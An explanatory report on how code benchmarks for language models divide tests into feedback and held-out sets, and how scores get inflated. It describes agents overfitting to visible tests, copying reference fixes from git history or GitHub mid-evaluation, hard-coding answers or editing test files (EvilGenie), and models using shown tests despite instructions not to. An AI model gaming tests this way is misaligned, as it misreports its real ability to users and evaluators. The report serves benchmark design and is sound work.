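# Separating feedback tests from held-out tests in code benchmarks for language models

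## How code benchmarks use tests, and how their scores become inflated

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. For each task, the model receives a description of what the code should do, often with an existing program, and returns new code. A script runs tests on that code and counts the task as solved if the tests pass. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and usually nobody reads the code. Some benchmarks let the model run some of the tests while it works, then grade the finished code on others it never saw.

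AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and software teams use them to choose one. The scores have climbed quickly. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the best model tested resolved 1.96% of the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on a successor benchmark. How much of such a score reflects programming skill depends on how good the tests are and how much of the tests and answers the model had already seen.

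### From a public repository to a task

A unit test is a few lines of code that run one small part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a test from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that `kernS` now turns that text into the right formula. The test checks no other input, so a project accumulates many tests, which together form its test suite.

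Take a made-up calendar library with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. (The sign `%` gives the remainder of a division.)

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A user complains that the function calls 1900 a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, so a maintainer corrects the line:

```python
def is_leap(year):
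    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The project now has four tests for the function:

| Test input | Right answer | Old code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | not a leap year | fails | passes |
| 2100 | not a leap year | fails | passes |
| 2000 | leap year | passes | passes |
| 2024 | leap year | passes | passes |

The maintainer's correction is the reference solution, which many papers call the gold patch (a patch is a file that lists the lines to change). The tests for 1900 and 2100 fail without the reference solution and pass with it. These fail-to-pass tests check whether new code repairs the fault. The tests for 2000 and 2024 pass both with and without the reference solution. These pass-to-pass tests detect whether a repair breaks something that used to work.

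SWE-bench applies the same scheme to real projects. On GitHub, users report faults in "issues", and developers propose changes in "pull requests", which maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each candidate, they added the new tests to the old code, ran them, applied the rest of the pull request and ran them again. They discarded candidates that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. Each task has an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and about 121 tests in total, and the average reference solution changes 32.8 lines.

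SWE-bench Verified gives a model the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but withholds the human fix and the tests that came with it (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

Later benchmark builders refined how they sorted tests and scaled up the search for tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) describes running the full test suite three times: on the old code, on the old code with the new tests, and on the old code with the new tests and the fix. The builders discard a pull request if any test passes without the fix and fails with it, because the human fix may have broken something. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports a search that began with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. The first large reduction came from excluding pull requests that contained no tests.

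Some builders write their tasks from scratch. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) has 185 small Python tasks, each with a reference solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 much larger tasks, up to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. In these benchmarks too, each reference solution proves that at least one program can pass all the tests for its task.

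Code can pass a task's tests without being correct. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails on all 642 of their tasks, but a model's code nearly always falls between the two. In the calendar library, for example, a function consisting of `return year in (2000, 2024)` passes all four tests but gives the wrong answer for 2028.

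### The refinement loop

Programmers usually write a version of their code, run the tests, read the failures and revise. When a benchmark lets a model do the same, the cycle is called a refinement loop. Zhao and colleagues formally define a loop in which an agent (a model that can edit files and run commands by itself) receives a specification and a set of tests, then writes code, runs the tests and revises, for up to *N* steps. Other loops are much shorter, such as the one Siddeeq and colleagues use, which allows one repair after a failed first attempt.

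Benchmark builders want the test-feedback loop in the evaluation because people now use models this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes a coding agent trained to run tests repeatedly until they pass. A benchmark that allows only one attempt cannot measure whether a model makes good use of a failure report, a criticism that *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, makes of earlier work. Zhao and colleagues also argue that agents on long projects produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only check. It is therefore worth finding out how far passing the tests justifies trusting the code.

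However, real bug reports seldom come with tests that a model could run. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* that several systems therefore generate tests from the issue text and refine the code against them. Their own refinement loop runs for up to 15 rounds. Such tests are guesses about what the project's maintainers wanted, so code can pass them without doing what the maintainers intended.

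Once a model has revised its code until certain tests pass, passing those tests is weak evidence that the code is right, wherever the tests came from. The usual remedy is to split the tests into feedback tests and held-out tests. The model may see the content or results of feedback tests while it revises its code. The benchmark uses held-out tests only to grade the final code, and never shows them to the model or runs them for it. If no test is in both groups, the split is called disjoint. For the calendar library, a benchmark builder might use 1900 and 2024 as feedback tests and hold out 2100 and 2000, which puts one fail-to-pass and one pass-to-pass test in each group.

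The feedback tests and the held-out tests belong to the same task and check the same code, unlike the more familiar machine learning practice of training on some tasks and testing on others.

Papers use different names for feedback tests and held-out tests. Siddeeq and colleagues call them public and hidden tests, Zhao and colleagues call them validation and held-out tests, and Ahmed and colleagues call them observed and hidden tests. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses "public" and "private", and *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) also uses "sample" for public tests. Other terms include "white-box" and "black-box".

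A test described as "hidden" can still guide the model's revisions. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) describes PAIR-BENCH, a benchmark that runs the model's code on hidden tests at every turn and groups the failures. A second model then writes a hint about one group, and the first model uses the hint to revise its code. These tests are feedback tests by the definitions above, because their results reach the first model through the hints, even though it never reads the tests.

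### Three routes to an inflated score

A model's score is inflated if it is higher than the model would earn on equally hard tasks whose tests and answers it had never been exposed to. A model can be exposed to them through feedback during the run, its training data, or the files and network connection it has while it works.

A model runs two feedback tests, for 1900 and 2024, on the old calendar code, and the 1900 test fails. The model changes the line to `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`. Both tests now pass, but the function still gives the wrong answer for 2100. The model could also write a less crude patch, `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`, which looks like a real attempt at the leap-year rule. This version passes the same two tests but gets 2000 wrong, which the old code had right. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "test overfitting" for code that passes the tests used while writing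 it but fails other valid tests of the same behaviour.

One real case comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages showed stored JSON data with Python's single quotes, where JSON requires double quotes. A system wrote a fix, which failed a generated test containing one simple dictionary. The refined code converted the value to JSON directly and passed. The project's own test also included a value that JSON cannot represent, which Django is supposed to display unchanged. The refined code displayed the placeholder for an empty field instead, so it failed that test. The generated test did not include such a value, so the error can be explained without any intention to cheat.

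Training data can also inflate scores. The calendar library is public, so its corrected line, its four tests and the discussion around them may all be in the model's training data. The presence of such material in the training data is called contamination. Memorisation is the model's ability to reproduce that material without working out the answer. A contaminated model can benefit even if it hasn't memorised anything word for word. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to a student who has seen the exam questions and solutions beforehand, and who will do better even without having learned the answers by heart.

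Brand and Denain point out that nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, come from Django, and that half of the 500 are based on issues from 2020 or earlier. Models have therefore had years of public copies of these issues and their code to learn from.

In the calendar example, a model with the repository in its training data might write out the maintainer's line from memory. A model that remembered only the tests could write `return year in (2000, 2024)`. Because the leap-year rule is common knowledge, the maintainer's line alone wouldn't show whether the model had recalled it or worked it out. Real fixes are longer and more distinctive, so reproducing one closely is better evidence of recall. OpenAI reports that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen,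 Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that each model studied recalled fixes or tests in more than 18% of tasks. A score that depends on recall is weak evidence of how well a model would fix a bug in a company's private code, where it has nothing to recall.

Finally, an agent can find the answer during the evaluation, without having memorized it in training. The agent works inside a container, a packaged copy of the project with everything needed to run it. If the container includes the project's history, stored in a system called git, and that history contains versions from after the fix, the agent can run `git log -p`, find the maintainer's correction and copy it. With internet access, it can get the same correction from GitHub. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) treats this kind of leakage as separate from contamination, because the information enters during the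 evaluation. The same task can be vulnerable to both. *SWE Atlas* (2026) acknowledges that the reference solutions to its refactoring tasks may appear in training data and, separately, that an agent may be able to look them up online.

Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in the original 731-task SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The other 114, about a third, seem to have depended on access to GitHub, though some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. It is less clear how the model solved the 237. It may have been able to solve them all along and copied because copying was easier, or it may have relied on what it remembered from training, which blocking the network cannot remove.

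Suppose the benchmark adopts the split described earlier. The model may run the tests for 1900 and 2024 as often as it likes, but its grade depends only on the tests for 2100 and 2000, which it does not see during the run. The split prevents a model from inflating its score by adding an exception for 1900, because that code fails the test for 2100. A model can still inflate its score by recalling the maintainer's line from training or pasting it from the project's history, because that line passes both held-out tests.

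## How builders divide a test suite

CodeAssay has 1,697 tests, too many to divide easily by hand, so Siddeeq and colleagues needed a partition rule, a procedure that assigns each of a task's tests to the feedback side or the held-out side. Each behaviour should have tests on both sides, because a grade cannot reflect a behaviour that no held-out test checks. But if the two sides are too alike, code fitted to the feedback tests will also pass the held-out tests.

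### By position in the file

Siddeeq and colleagues assign the test functions in each task's test file alternately, in file order, to a feedback set and a held-out set. When the number is odd, the extra test goes to the held-out set. They copy the opening lines of the file, which load libraries and set up shared values, into both sets so that each runs by itself. This gives 799 feedback tests and 898 held-out tests over 185 tasks, a difference of 99 because 99 tasks had an odd number of tests. Every task has at least two tests in each set, and no test function is in both.

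Anyone can reproduce a split that alternates tests between the feedback and held-out sets in file order, and a builder's opinion of a test doesn't affect where it goes. If neighbouring tests in the file check the same behaviour, alternating also puts tests of that behaviour in both sets.

Siddeeq and colleagues wrote CodeAssay's tasks themselves, with reference solutions of about 20 lines and an average of 9.2 tests. The rule uses only the order of the tests, so it would transfer to a real project's suite, but they did not try it on one. The rule counts only top-level test functions, while many real projects put tests inside classes or run one test function on dozens of inputs. A builder would have to decide whether a function run on dozens of inputs counts as one test or dozens.

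Alternation also handles near-copies badly. Take a made-up date parser, a function that turns text into a date, with ten tests in this order:

| No. | Input | Right answer | Alternation | Near-copies grouped first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024-03-05 | 5 March 2024 | feedback | feedback |
| 2 | 2024-03-06 | 6 March 2024 | held-out | feedback |
| 3 | 2024-03-07 | 7 March 2024 | feedback | feedback |
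| 4 | 5 March 2024 | 5 March 2024 | held-out | held-out |
| 5 | 5 Mar 2024 | 5 March 2024 | feedback | feedback |
| 6 | 2024-02-29 | 29 February 2024 | held-out | held-out |
| 7 | 2023-02-29 | error | feedback | feedback |
| 8 | 2024-13-01 | error | held-out | held-out |
| 9 | (empty text) | error | feedback | feedback |
| 10 | 2024-03-05 with a space on each side | 5 March 2024 | held-out | held-out |

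The first three tests differ only in the last digit. Alternation puts tests 1 and 3 on the feedback side and test 2 on the held-out side. Suppose a model passes tests 1 and 3 with this shortcut:

```python
if text.startswith("2024-03-0"):
    return date(2024, 3, int(text[-1]))
```

The shortcut also passes test 2, although the model had no access to that test. The five held-out tests are therefore effectively little more than four. A benchmark that reports the percentage of held-out tests passed gives the shortcut a score of 20%. Requiring every held-out test to pass is safer, because a parser with no other code for numeric dates fails test 6.

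A builder can prevent this by first grouping the near-copies and then alternating between groups, as in the last column. Tests 1, 2 and 3 are now all on the feedback side, and no held-out test has a near-copy there. The division becomes six and four instead of five and five. Tests 6 and 10 use the same numeric format, so the held-out side still checks it.

A held-out test that nearly copies a feedback test still has some value because it can expose hard-coded answers. A lookup table containing only the answers to tests 1 and 3 would fail test 2. In the calendar library, the tests for 1900 and 2100 are also closely related, and holding out 2100 exposes the special exception for 1900. However, a near-copy won't expose a rule that is just broad enough to cover both tests.

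Near-copies are better identified by the bugs they detect than by their text. Tests 6 and 7 also differ by one digit, but one checks that the parser accepts a real leap day and the other that it rejects a false one. Software that compared only the text of the tests might put them in the same group. If two tests catch exactly the same bugs, the second adds nothing to the first, however different they look.

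### By random draw

In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) split the tests at random rather than by position. Their system, Discovery Agent, receives examples of a hidden function's inputs and outputs and has to write the function. It might see that 12 gives [2, 2, 3] and 30 gives [2, 3, 5], and have to work out that the function finds prime factors. Each of the 125 tasks has 8 visible examples, which serve as feedback tests, and 15 held-out ones.

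Their generator draws the feedback examples with random seed 42 and the held-out examples with seed 999. A seed is a number that fixes a sequence of random choices, so others can repeat the draw. The generator draws more candidates than it needs, removes repeated inputs, and deletes every held-out candidate whose input also appears among the feedback candidates. If too few remain, it draws again with backup seeds.

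Dong and colleagues say that this keeps the inputs disjoint "whenever the task domain permits". For example, a function that takes a single decimal digit has only ten possible inputs, too few to fill 23 places without repeats. The deletion step also doesn't remove near-copies such as "2024-03-05" and "2024-03-06", since they are different inputs. For some tasks, the generator inserts a few standard edge cases before it draws at random. If both pools start with the same edge cases, the deletion step removes them from the held-out side, so only the feedback side keeps these unusual inputs, which often expose a wrong program.

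Held-out tests still catch many faulty programs that feedback tests miss. In an analysis of 115 runs, Dong and colleagues found 36 programs that passed every feedback example in the final stage but failed at least one held-out example.

They can generate as many examples as they like, because the hidden function supplies the right answer for any input. A repository has a fixed set of tests, and a random draw can leave gaps in it. Suppose a behaviour has *t* tests and the builder tosses a fair coin for each. The held-out side gets none of them only if every toss sends its test to the feedback side. Each toss does so with probability 1/2, so the probability that all of them do is

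$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t = 2^{-t}.$$

If a builder holds out half the tests at random, a behaviour with one test has a 50% chance of having no held-out test. The chance falls to 25% with two tests, 12.5% with three and about 3% with five. In a suite with 40 behaviours and two tests for each, ten behaviours will on average have no held-out test, and a model could get all ten wrong without lowering its held-out score. If the builder holds out a share *h* of the tests instead of half, the probability for a behaviour with *t* tests is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

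Assigning tests by coin toss also usually separates near-copies. Three near-copies all land on the same side only a quarter of the time.

A more careful builder would sort the tests by behaviour, group the near-copies within each behaviour, and divide the groups so that the feedback and held-out sets each get at least one group per behaviour. If a behaviour has only one group, both sets can't cover it without splitting near-copies between them.

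### By date

SWE-bench divides tests by when they entered the project. The model can run the tests that were in the repository before the fix, but the tests added with the fix stay hidden. If the calendar library's maintainer added the tests for 1900 and 2100 with the fix, those two would be held out and the older tests for 2000 and 2024 would be visible.

The builder has no choices to make, and the arrangement resembles ordinary maintenance, where a programmer starting to fix a bug has only the old tests. Automated systems use the old tests too. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system called Agentless, which generates up to 40 candidate fixes and chooses among them using the repository's existing tests and a new test that it generates from the issue.

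The old tests are little help with the reported fault, since the project's suite normally passed while the fault was there. They mostly show a model when it has broken something else. Because the old, visible tests and the new, hidden tests check different things, comparing their pass rates reveals little about overfitting. A model that misunderstood the issue would also pass the old tests and fail the new ones.

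The feedback tests and the grading tests also overlap. SWE-bench grades partly with pass-to-pass tests, many of which were in the repository before the fix. The model can run these while it works, so they are feedback tests by the definitions used here, and only the tests that came with the fix are held out.

For one experiment, Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues divided the grading tests by role instead. On 449 tasks, they revealed the fail-to-pass tests to the repair system and kept the pass-to-pass tests hidden. They wanted to know how much a system could gain at most from seeing the project's real tests, and did not propose this as a way to run a benchmark. As a general rule it would have an obvious hole, because no held-out test would check the repair itself. In the calendar library, a model could write

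```python
return year % 4 == 0 and year not in (1900, 2100)
```

This passes the two revealed tests and the two hidden ones, and still calls 2200 a leap year.

### By what the tests check

Builders who write their own tests can choose how their feedback and held-out tests differ. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues use feedback tests that each check one feature and held-out tests that each combine several. For a database program, separate feedback tests check that it can select columns, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might send one query that joins two tables, groups the result by a joined column and filters the groups.

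The 30 tasks average 59 feedback tests and 93 held-out tests each. The number of combinations available to hold out grows quickly with the number of features. Four features can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four triples and one set of all four). Zhao and colleagues argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification already says that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

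Near-copies are hardly a concern under this rule, since a query that uses four features at once is very different from a test of one of them. The difficulty of the held-out tests is more of a problem. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on the held-out tests from the pass rate on the feedback tests for the same code. They interpret a positive difference, which this report calls the feedback gap, as evidence that the agent optimised for the visible tests. But making features work together is harder than making each work separately, so a programmer who had never seen the feedback tests might also do worse on the combinations. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in difficulty.

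Existing projects may not have enough tests that combine features for this rule to work. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, includes a survey of the test suites in its 200 repositories. Of these, 141 had tests, most or all of which were unit tests of internal code. End-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would, were much rarer. A builder who divided such a suite by level would have many single-feature tests to show and few combinations to hold out.

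Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, divides tests by variant. The tests check a prompt that tells a language model how to behave, for example as a customer service agent. One coding agent generates the tests from a specification, and a second, running on the same model, revises the prompt until the feedback tests pass. The specification contains a decision tree. For each branch, the main case becomes a feedback test and variations on it become held-out tests. For a rule about refunds, a feedback test might make an ordinary request, while held-out tests might reword the request, set the order's value exactly at the refund limit, or change one condition and check that the decision changes too.

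Rehan makes between 40% and 70% of the tests visible, varying the proportion with the complexity of the specification so that every kind of behaviour has enough held-out tests. For example, the customer service specification typically had 47 feedback tests and 45 held-out tests. Because the rule works branch by branch, it avoids the gaps left by assigning tests with coin tosses.

However, it deliberately puts near-copies on opposite sides of the split. This makes some sense for testing a prompt, because a language model may respond differently when a customer rewords a request. For a date parser, the equivalent would be changing one digit. The boundary cases are more demanding tests of both.

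Rehan ran the procedure three times on each of four specifications. In 11 of the 12 runs, the prompt eventually passed all its feedback tests, and those prompts passed 97% of the held-out tests on average. When Rehan then changed the requirements, only 7 of 12 runs succeeded, and their prompts passed 78% of the held-out tests. These rates combine reworded requests and boundary cases, so they don't show which kind caused the failures.

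For use outside the benchmark, Rehan recommends moving any held-out test that fails to the feedback side and revising the prompt again. That makes sense for a company that wants a working product. But each test that moves is no longer held out, so unless someone writes new ones, the held-out side shrinks to the tests the prompt already passes.

To apply the variant rule to an existing repository, a builder would first have to sort the tests into main cases and variants, because project maintainers rarely label them that way. Rehan's test generator writes the variants itself, so the main case is already identified.

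### Showing every test or none

Some benchmarks do not divide the suite. In *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed the core code from 54 Python libraries and asked agents to reimplement it from the documentation. The agents could run all the libraries' unit tests as often as they liked, and their score was the pass rate on those same tests.

A whole library is too large to write correctly in one attempt, so Zhao, Jiang and colleagues let agents see all the tests to measure whether the agents could learn from error messages. On 16 of the easier libraries, the best model passed 17.8% of the tests with its first draft and 29.3% after revising its code using automatic code checks and test results. Without held-out tests, nobody can tell how much of that increase came from better code and how much from code fitted to the tests. This may have seemed a minor worry in 2024, since agents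 failed most of the tests even when they could see them.

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes giving agents in training the tests that will be used to grade their code, because the tests allow no deviation from the expected implementation and are extremely hard to pass without seeing them. Before the final check, the original tests replace the copies in the agent's workspace, so an agent cannot pass by editing the tests, though it can still write code tailored to them.

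*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has 104 tasks in which an agent writes a Python library from a requirements document and an empty folder. The original project's full test suite determines the score, and the agent sees none of it in the standard setting. This keeps all the tests useful for grading, but the document must supply everything the agent might otherwise have learned from them. The documents average nearly 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Annotators used a program to list every function and class in the original code, then described each one, because a single missing detail could make a task impossible.

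Li, Ahmed and colleagues also withhold every test in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents translate 21 programs into another programming language. They convert the projects' own tests into 11,616 tests that use only the command line or web interface, so the same tests work in either language. They criticise earlier translation benchmarks for showing agents the tests, which let the agents fit their code to those tests. Hiding the tests disadvantages agents less here than in NL2Repo-Bench, because they can consult the complete original program.

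*Zero2Repo* (2026), another benchmark for writing repositories from scratch, withholds its tests and gives no feedback on whether the work would be accepted. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) presents SplitBench, which splits each test in two, rather than dividing the suite into visible and hidden sets. It runs the agent's code on the test inputs while a separate program keeps the expected answers. The agent gets no grading results.

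### Few benchmarks divide an existing suite

Among the benchmarks described so far, only SWE-bench and its descendants leave part of a project's own test suite visible and hold out another part, and the project's history determines the split. The clearest case of a deliberate split is *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original program and score their own code on the visible tests without ending the session.

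Each program in MirrorCode has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the program's original suite, and others come from real data or were generated with the help of a language model. Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average, saying that an agent that could see every test could build a lookup table of inputs and outputs instead of writing the program.

Holding out a third of the tests is enough to catch a pure lookup table, which would fail nearly all of them. It is less reliable for catching subtler faults. If a builder held out 34% of a suite at random, a behaviour with three tests would have no held-out test about 29% of the time (0.66 cubed). Suites as large as MirrorCode's reduce this risk, since a behaviour with ten tests would have no held-out test less than 2% of the time.

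Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also hold out some tests in *EvilGenie*, but their tasks are short programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They wanted to catch agents that cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. A language model that read the code was very good at spotting clear cases, and the held-out tests added little to detection.

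Most of the test suites found in *ProgramBench*'s survey depended on how the original code was organised, which may explain why so few builders divide an existing suite. When an agent writes a program from scratch and organises it differently, such tests fail even if the program works. Builders of from-scratch benchmarks therefore tend to write or generate new tests, which lets them design both the feedback tests and the held-out tests from the start. Bug-fixing benchmarks have less of this problem because the agent keeps the project's structure. Their builders can keep things simple by withholding all the new tests, which avoids having to choose a rule for dividing them.

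### The cost in grading power

A test that a builder moves to the feedback side can no longer serve as an unseen check. Siddeeq and colleagues used mutation testing to measure how much this weakens the unseen tests. A tool makes many copies of a reference solution, each with one small bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. It runs the tests on every copy and counts a bug as detected if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of bugs detected.

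Altering the 185 reference solutions produced 4,008 copies, each with one bug. The full suites detected 3,311 of the bugs, a mutation score of 82.6%. The held-out tests alone detected 2,999, or 74.8%. They missed 1,009 bugs, 45% more than the 697 that the full suites missed.

Both scores are lower bounds, because some alterations do not change what a program does, so no test could detect them. Siddeeq and colleagues also caution that the scores do not show that the two sides are balanced.

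The held-out side has 53% of the tests but keeps 90.6% of the detections, so most bugs that the full suite detects make at least one held-out test fail. Some of this overlap between the two sides is harmless, because a serious bug makes many different tests fail. But near-copies of the same test on opposite sides of the split would produce the same pattern, so a high held-out mutation score does not prove that the division is good.

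The other 312 bugs trip only feedback tests. The calendar library shows how this can happen. With the tests for 1900 and 2024 on the feedback side, change one digit in the correct solution:

```python
return year % 5 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The function now treats only multiples of five as possible leap years. It still gives the right answers for 2100 and 2000, so it passes both held-out tests. Only the 2024 test, which is a feedback test, detects the bug.

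CodeAssay grades on the held-out tests alone, so a program that still fails a feedback test after its repair can count as solved. A builder can prevent this by requiring the final code to pass both sets of tests, as MirrorCode does. In CodeAssay, this would restore the full suites' 82.6% detection rate for the kind of bugs that mutation testing creates. It would not help with code that a model has fitted to the feedback tests, because that code already passes them.

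The downside of dividing a suite also depends on how many tests it has. With a thousand tests, MirrorCode can hold out a third and still check a program thoroughly. A builder can't divide the tests for a bug fix that came with a single fail-to-pass test. If the model sees that test, no held-out test checks the repair, and if it doesn't, the model gets no direct feedback on the fault it is supposed to fix.

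## What the model learns from feedback tests

A model can be allowed to run a test without being able to read it. The benchmark's software runs the test and determines what the model receives, which can be a single word or the test's full source code.

Take the calendar library with its old line, `return year % 4 == 0`, and two feedback tests, for 1900 and 2024. From least to most, the model could receive:

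| Feedback | In the calendar library |
|---|---|
| One verdict | failed |
| A count | 1 of 2 tests passed |
| Names of the failing tests | `test_century_year` |
| Error message | `is_leap(1900)` returned True, expected False |
| Test source | `assert not is_leap(1900)` and `assert is_leap(2024)` |

Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that passes a test for 2024 but fails one for 1900. If the model sees only that a test failed, it has to find the fault from the task description. If it sees the error message, it has the input and the right answer, which is enough to add an exception for 1900. If it sees the tests' source code, it also sees the test that already passes, so it could write `return year == 2024` and pass both.

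The first three kinds of feedback have a definite size in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A verdict carries one bit. A count over 100 tests has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. A list of failing tests carries up to 100 bits, one for each test, even if the test names are meaningless numbers. Error messages and source code have no fixed limit.

Adding error messages to the names of failed tests doesn't always make feedback more useful. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, give coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests for changes to one project and run hidden tests after each request. One project is Cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. An agent had added three decorators (labels that a programmer puts above a function), each of which worked on its own. The next request was to make them work when stacked together.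 The agent did this, but two of the decorators stopped working alone. Its code passed all 41 application tests visible to the agent but failed two of the 197 hidden tests that protect existing behaviour, `test_argument_decorator` and `test_option_decorator`. The agent wasn't told about these failures. If it had been, the test names would have pointed it to the right part of the code, but the error message, "False is not true", would have added almost nothing.

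### The same tasks with four kinds of feedback

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same five tasks under four feedback settings. The tasks involve firmware, the software that runs inside a device. In the easiest task, the firmware controls the pump of a water tank. The pump must switch on below level 30 and off above 80, keep its previous state in between, and switch off if the sensor sends nothing for more than a second. An agent that tests only the two thresholds can write code that passes all its own tests but still gets the middle range or the timeout wrong.

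The same hidden tests determine the result in every setting:

- **One-shot:** the agent submits once and has no tools for checking its work.
- **Self-testing:** the agent can write its own tests and run its firmware on a simulated chip, but it submits once and hears nothing from the hidden tests.
- **Pass/fail:** the agent can resubmit within a one-hour limit, and after each submission it learns only whether the hidden tests passed.
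- **Detailed:** the agent can resubmit and also sees how the hidden tests failed.

Each model attempted each task three times, which makes 15 runs per setting.

| Runs passed | One-shot | Self-testing | Pass/fail | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
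| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The agents' own tests hardly helped. Cuadron and Gupta found something similar with newer models. Of the submissions that failed their hidden tests, 59% came after the agent's local tests had all passed. A model that has misread a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in its tests.

Results from the hidden tests helped more. Telling the model only whether it had passed added nine passes, and giving details added another eight. Some of the nine may come from the extra submissions allowed in the pass/fail setting rather than from what the model learned. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed 64% of the time with two independent attempts, even if the first taught it only that it had to try again.

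Differences between individual models are less certain. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs on each side of a comparison, the experiment would reliably detect only gaps of about seven runs or more. Still, the choice of setting could easily change how two models compare. Qwen3.5-27B passed more than twice as many runs as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when both had to check their own work, but only two more runs when both received detailed feedback.

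In the pass/fail and detailed settings, the model gets feedback from the same tests that grade its code, as in *Commit0*, so the 56 passes don't measure how much of the improvement would carry over to other tests. García-Carrasco and colleagues treat the detailed setting as a diagnostic upper limit and use the self-testing setting for their main results.

### A verdict or a list of names

Cuadron and Gupta separated the value of telling an agent that its code failed from the value of telling it which tests failed. They took submissions that had failed the hidden tests, restored the code and the conversation to that point, and told the agent that verification had failed. The agent then had one chance to repair its work. In another version, the message also named the failing tests.

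OpenAI's GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failures after the bare message and 46% with the names. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did almost the same, repairing 30% and 47%. Repeating the bare message after every failed repair led to more repairs, but both models needed three or four rounds to match one round with the names. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the failures remained.

Names mattered even more when the agent had to make the repair in a new conversation, with no memory of writing the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then repaired 17% of its failures after one bare message, 29% after up to four, and 45% after one message with names. But the agent also changed more code when it was given names, and 12% of those repair rounds broke a test of existing behaviour, compared with 7% after the bare message.

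### What models gain from reading the tests

Feedback reveals the most when the model can read the tests themselves. *NL2Repo-Bench* normally gives agents only a requirements document from which to write a Python library, but in one experiment it also gave them the whole grading suite. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18 out of 104. The gain was about 21 points for the smallest libraries and 10 or 11 for the largest, where the score reached only 35.6%.

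Even when the model could see the tests used for grading, its score stayed under 60%. The model dates from 2025, so this result is weak evidence of how current ones would perform. The 19-point gain is more informative. *NL2Repo-Bench* lists mismatched function signatures and class attributes among the common reasons for failure, and tests show exactly which names and arguments the code needs. Some of the gain probably came from such details and some from code written to fit the particular test inputs, in unknown proportions.

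In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) asked whether an instruction could stop models from using tests they can see. They gave models 148 hard Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and included the tasks' 854 tests in the prompts. The models could read the tests but not run them. In one version of the prompt, the researchers added, "You must NOT use them to write your code."

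Telling the models not to use the tests they were shown made almost no difference to their scores. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 23.6% of the tasks on its first attempt without the tests, 54.7% with them, and 56.8% with them when told not to use them. Four of the five models scored slightly higher with this instruction than without it. Three of them did react to the instruction by staying much closer to the code they had written without any tests, but their code passed just as often.

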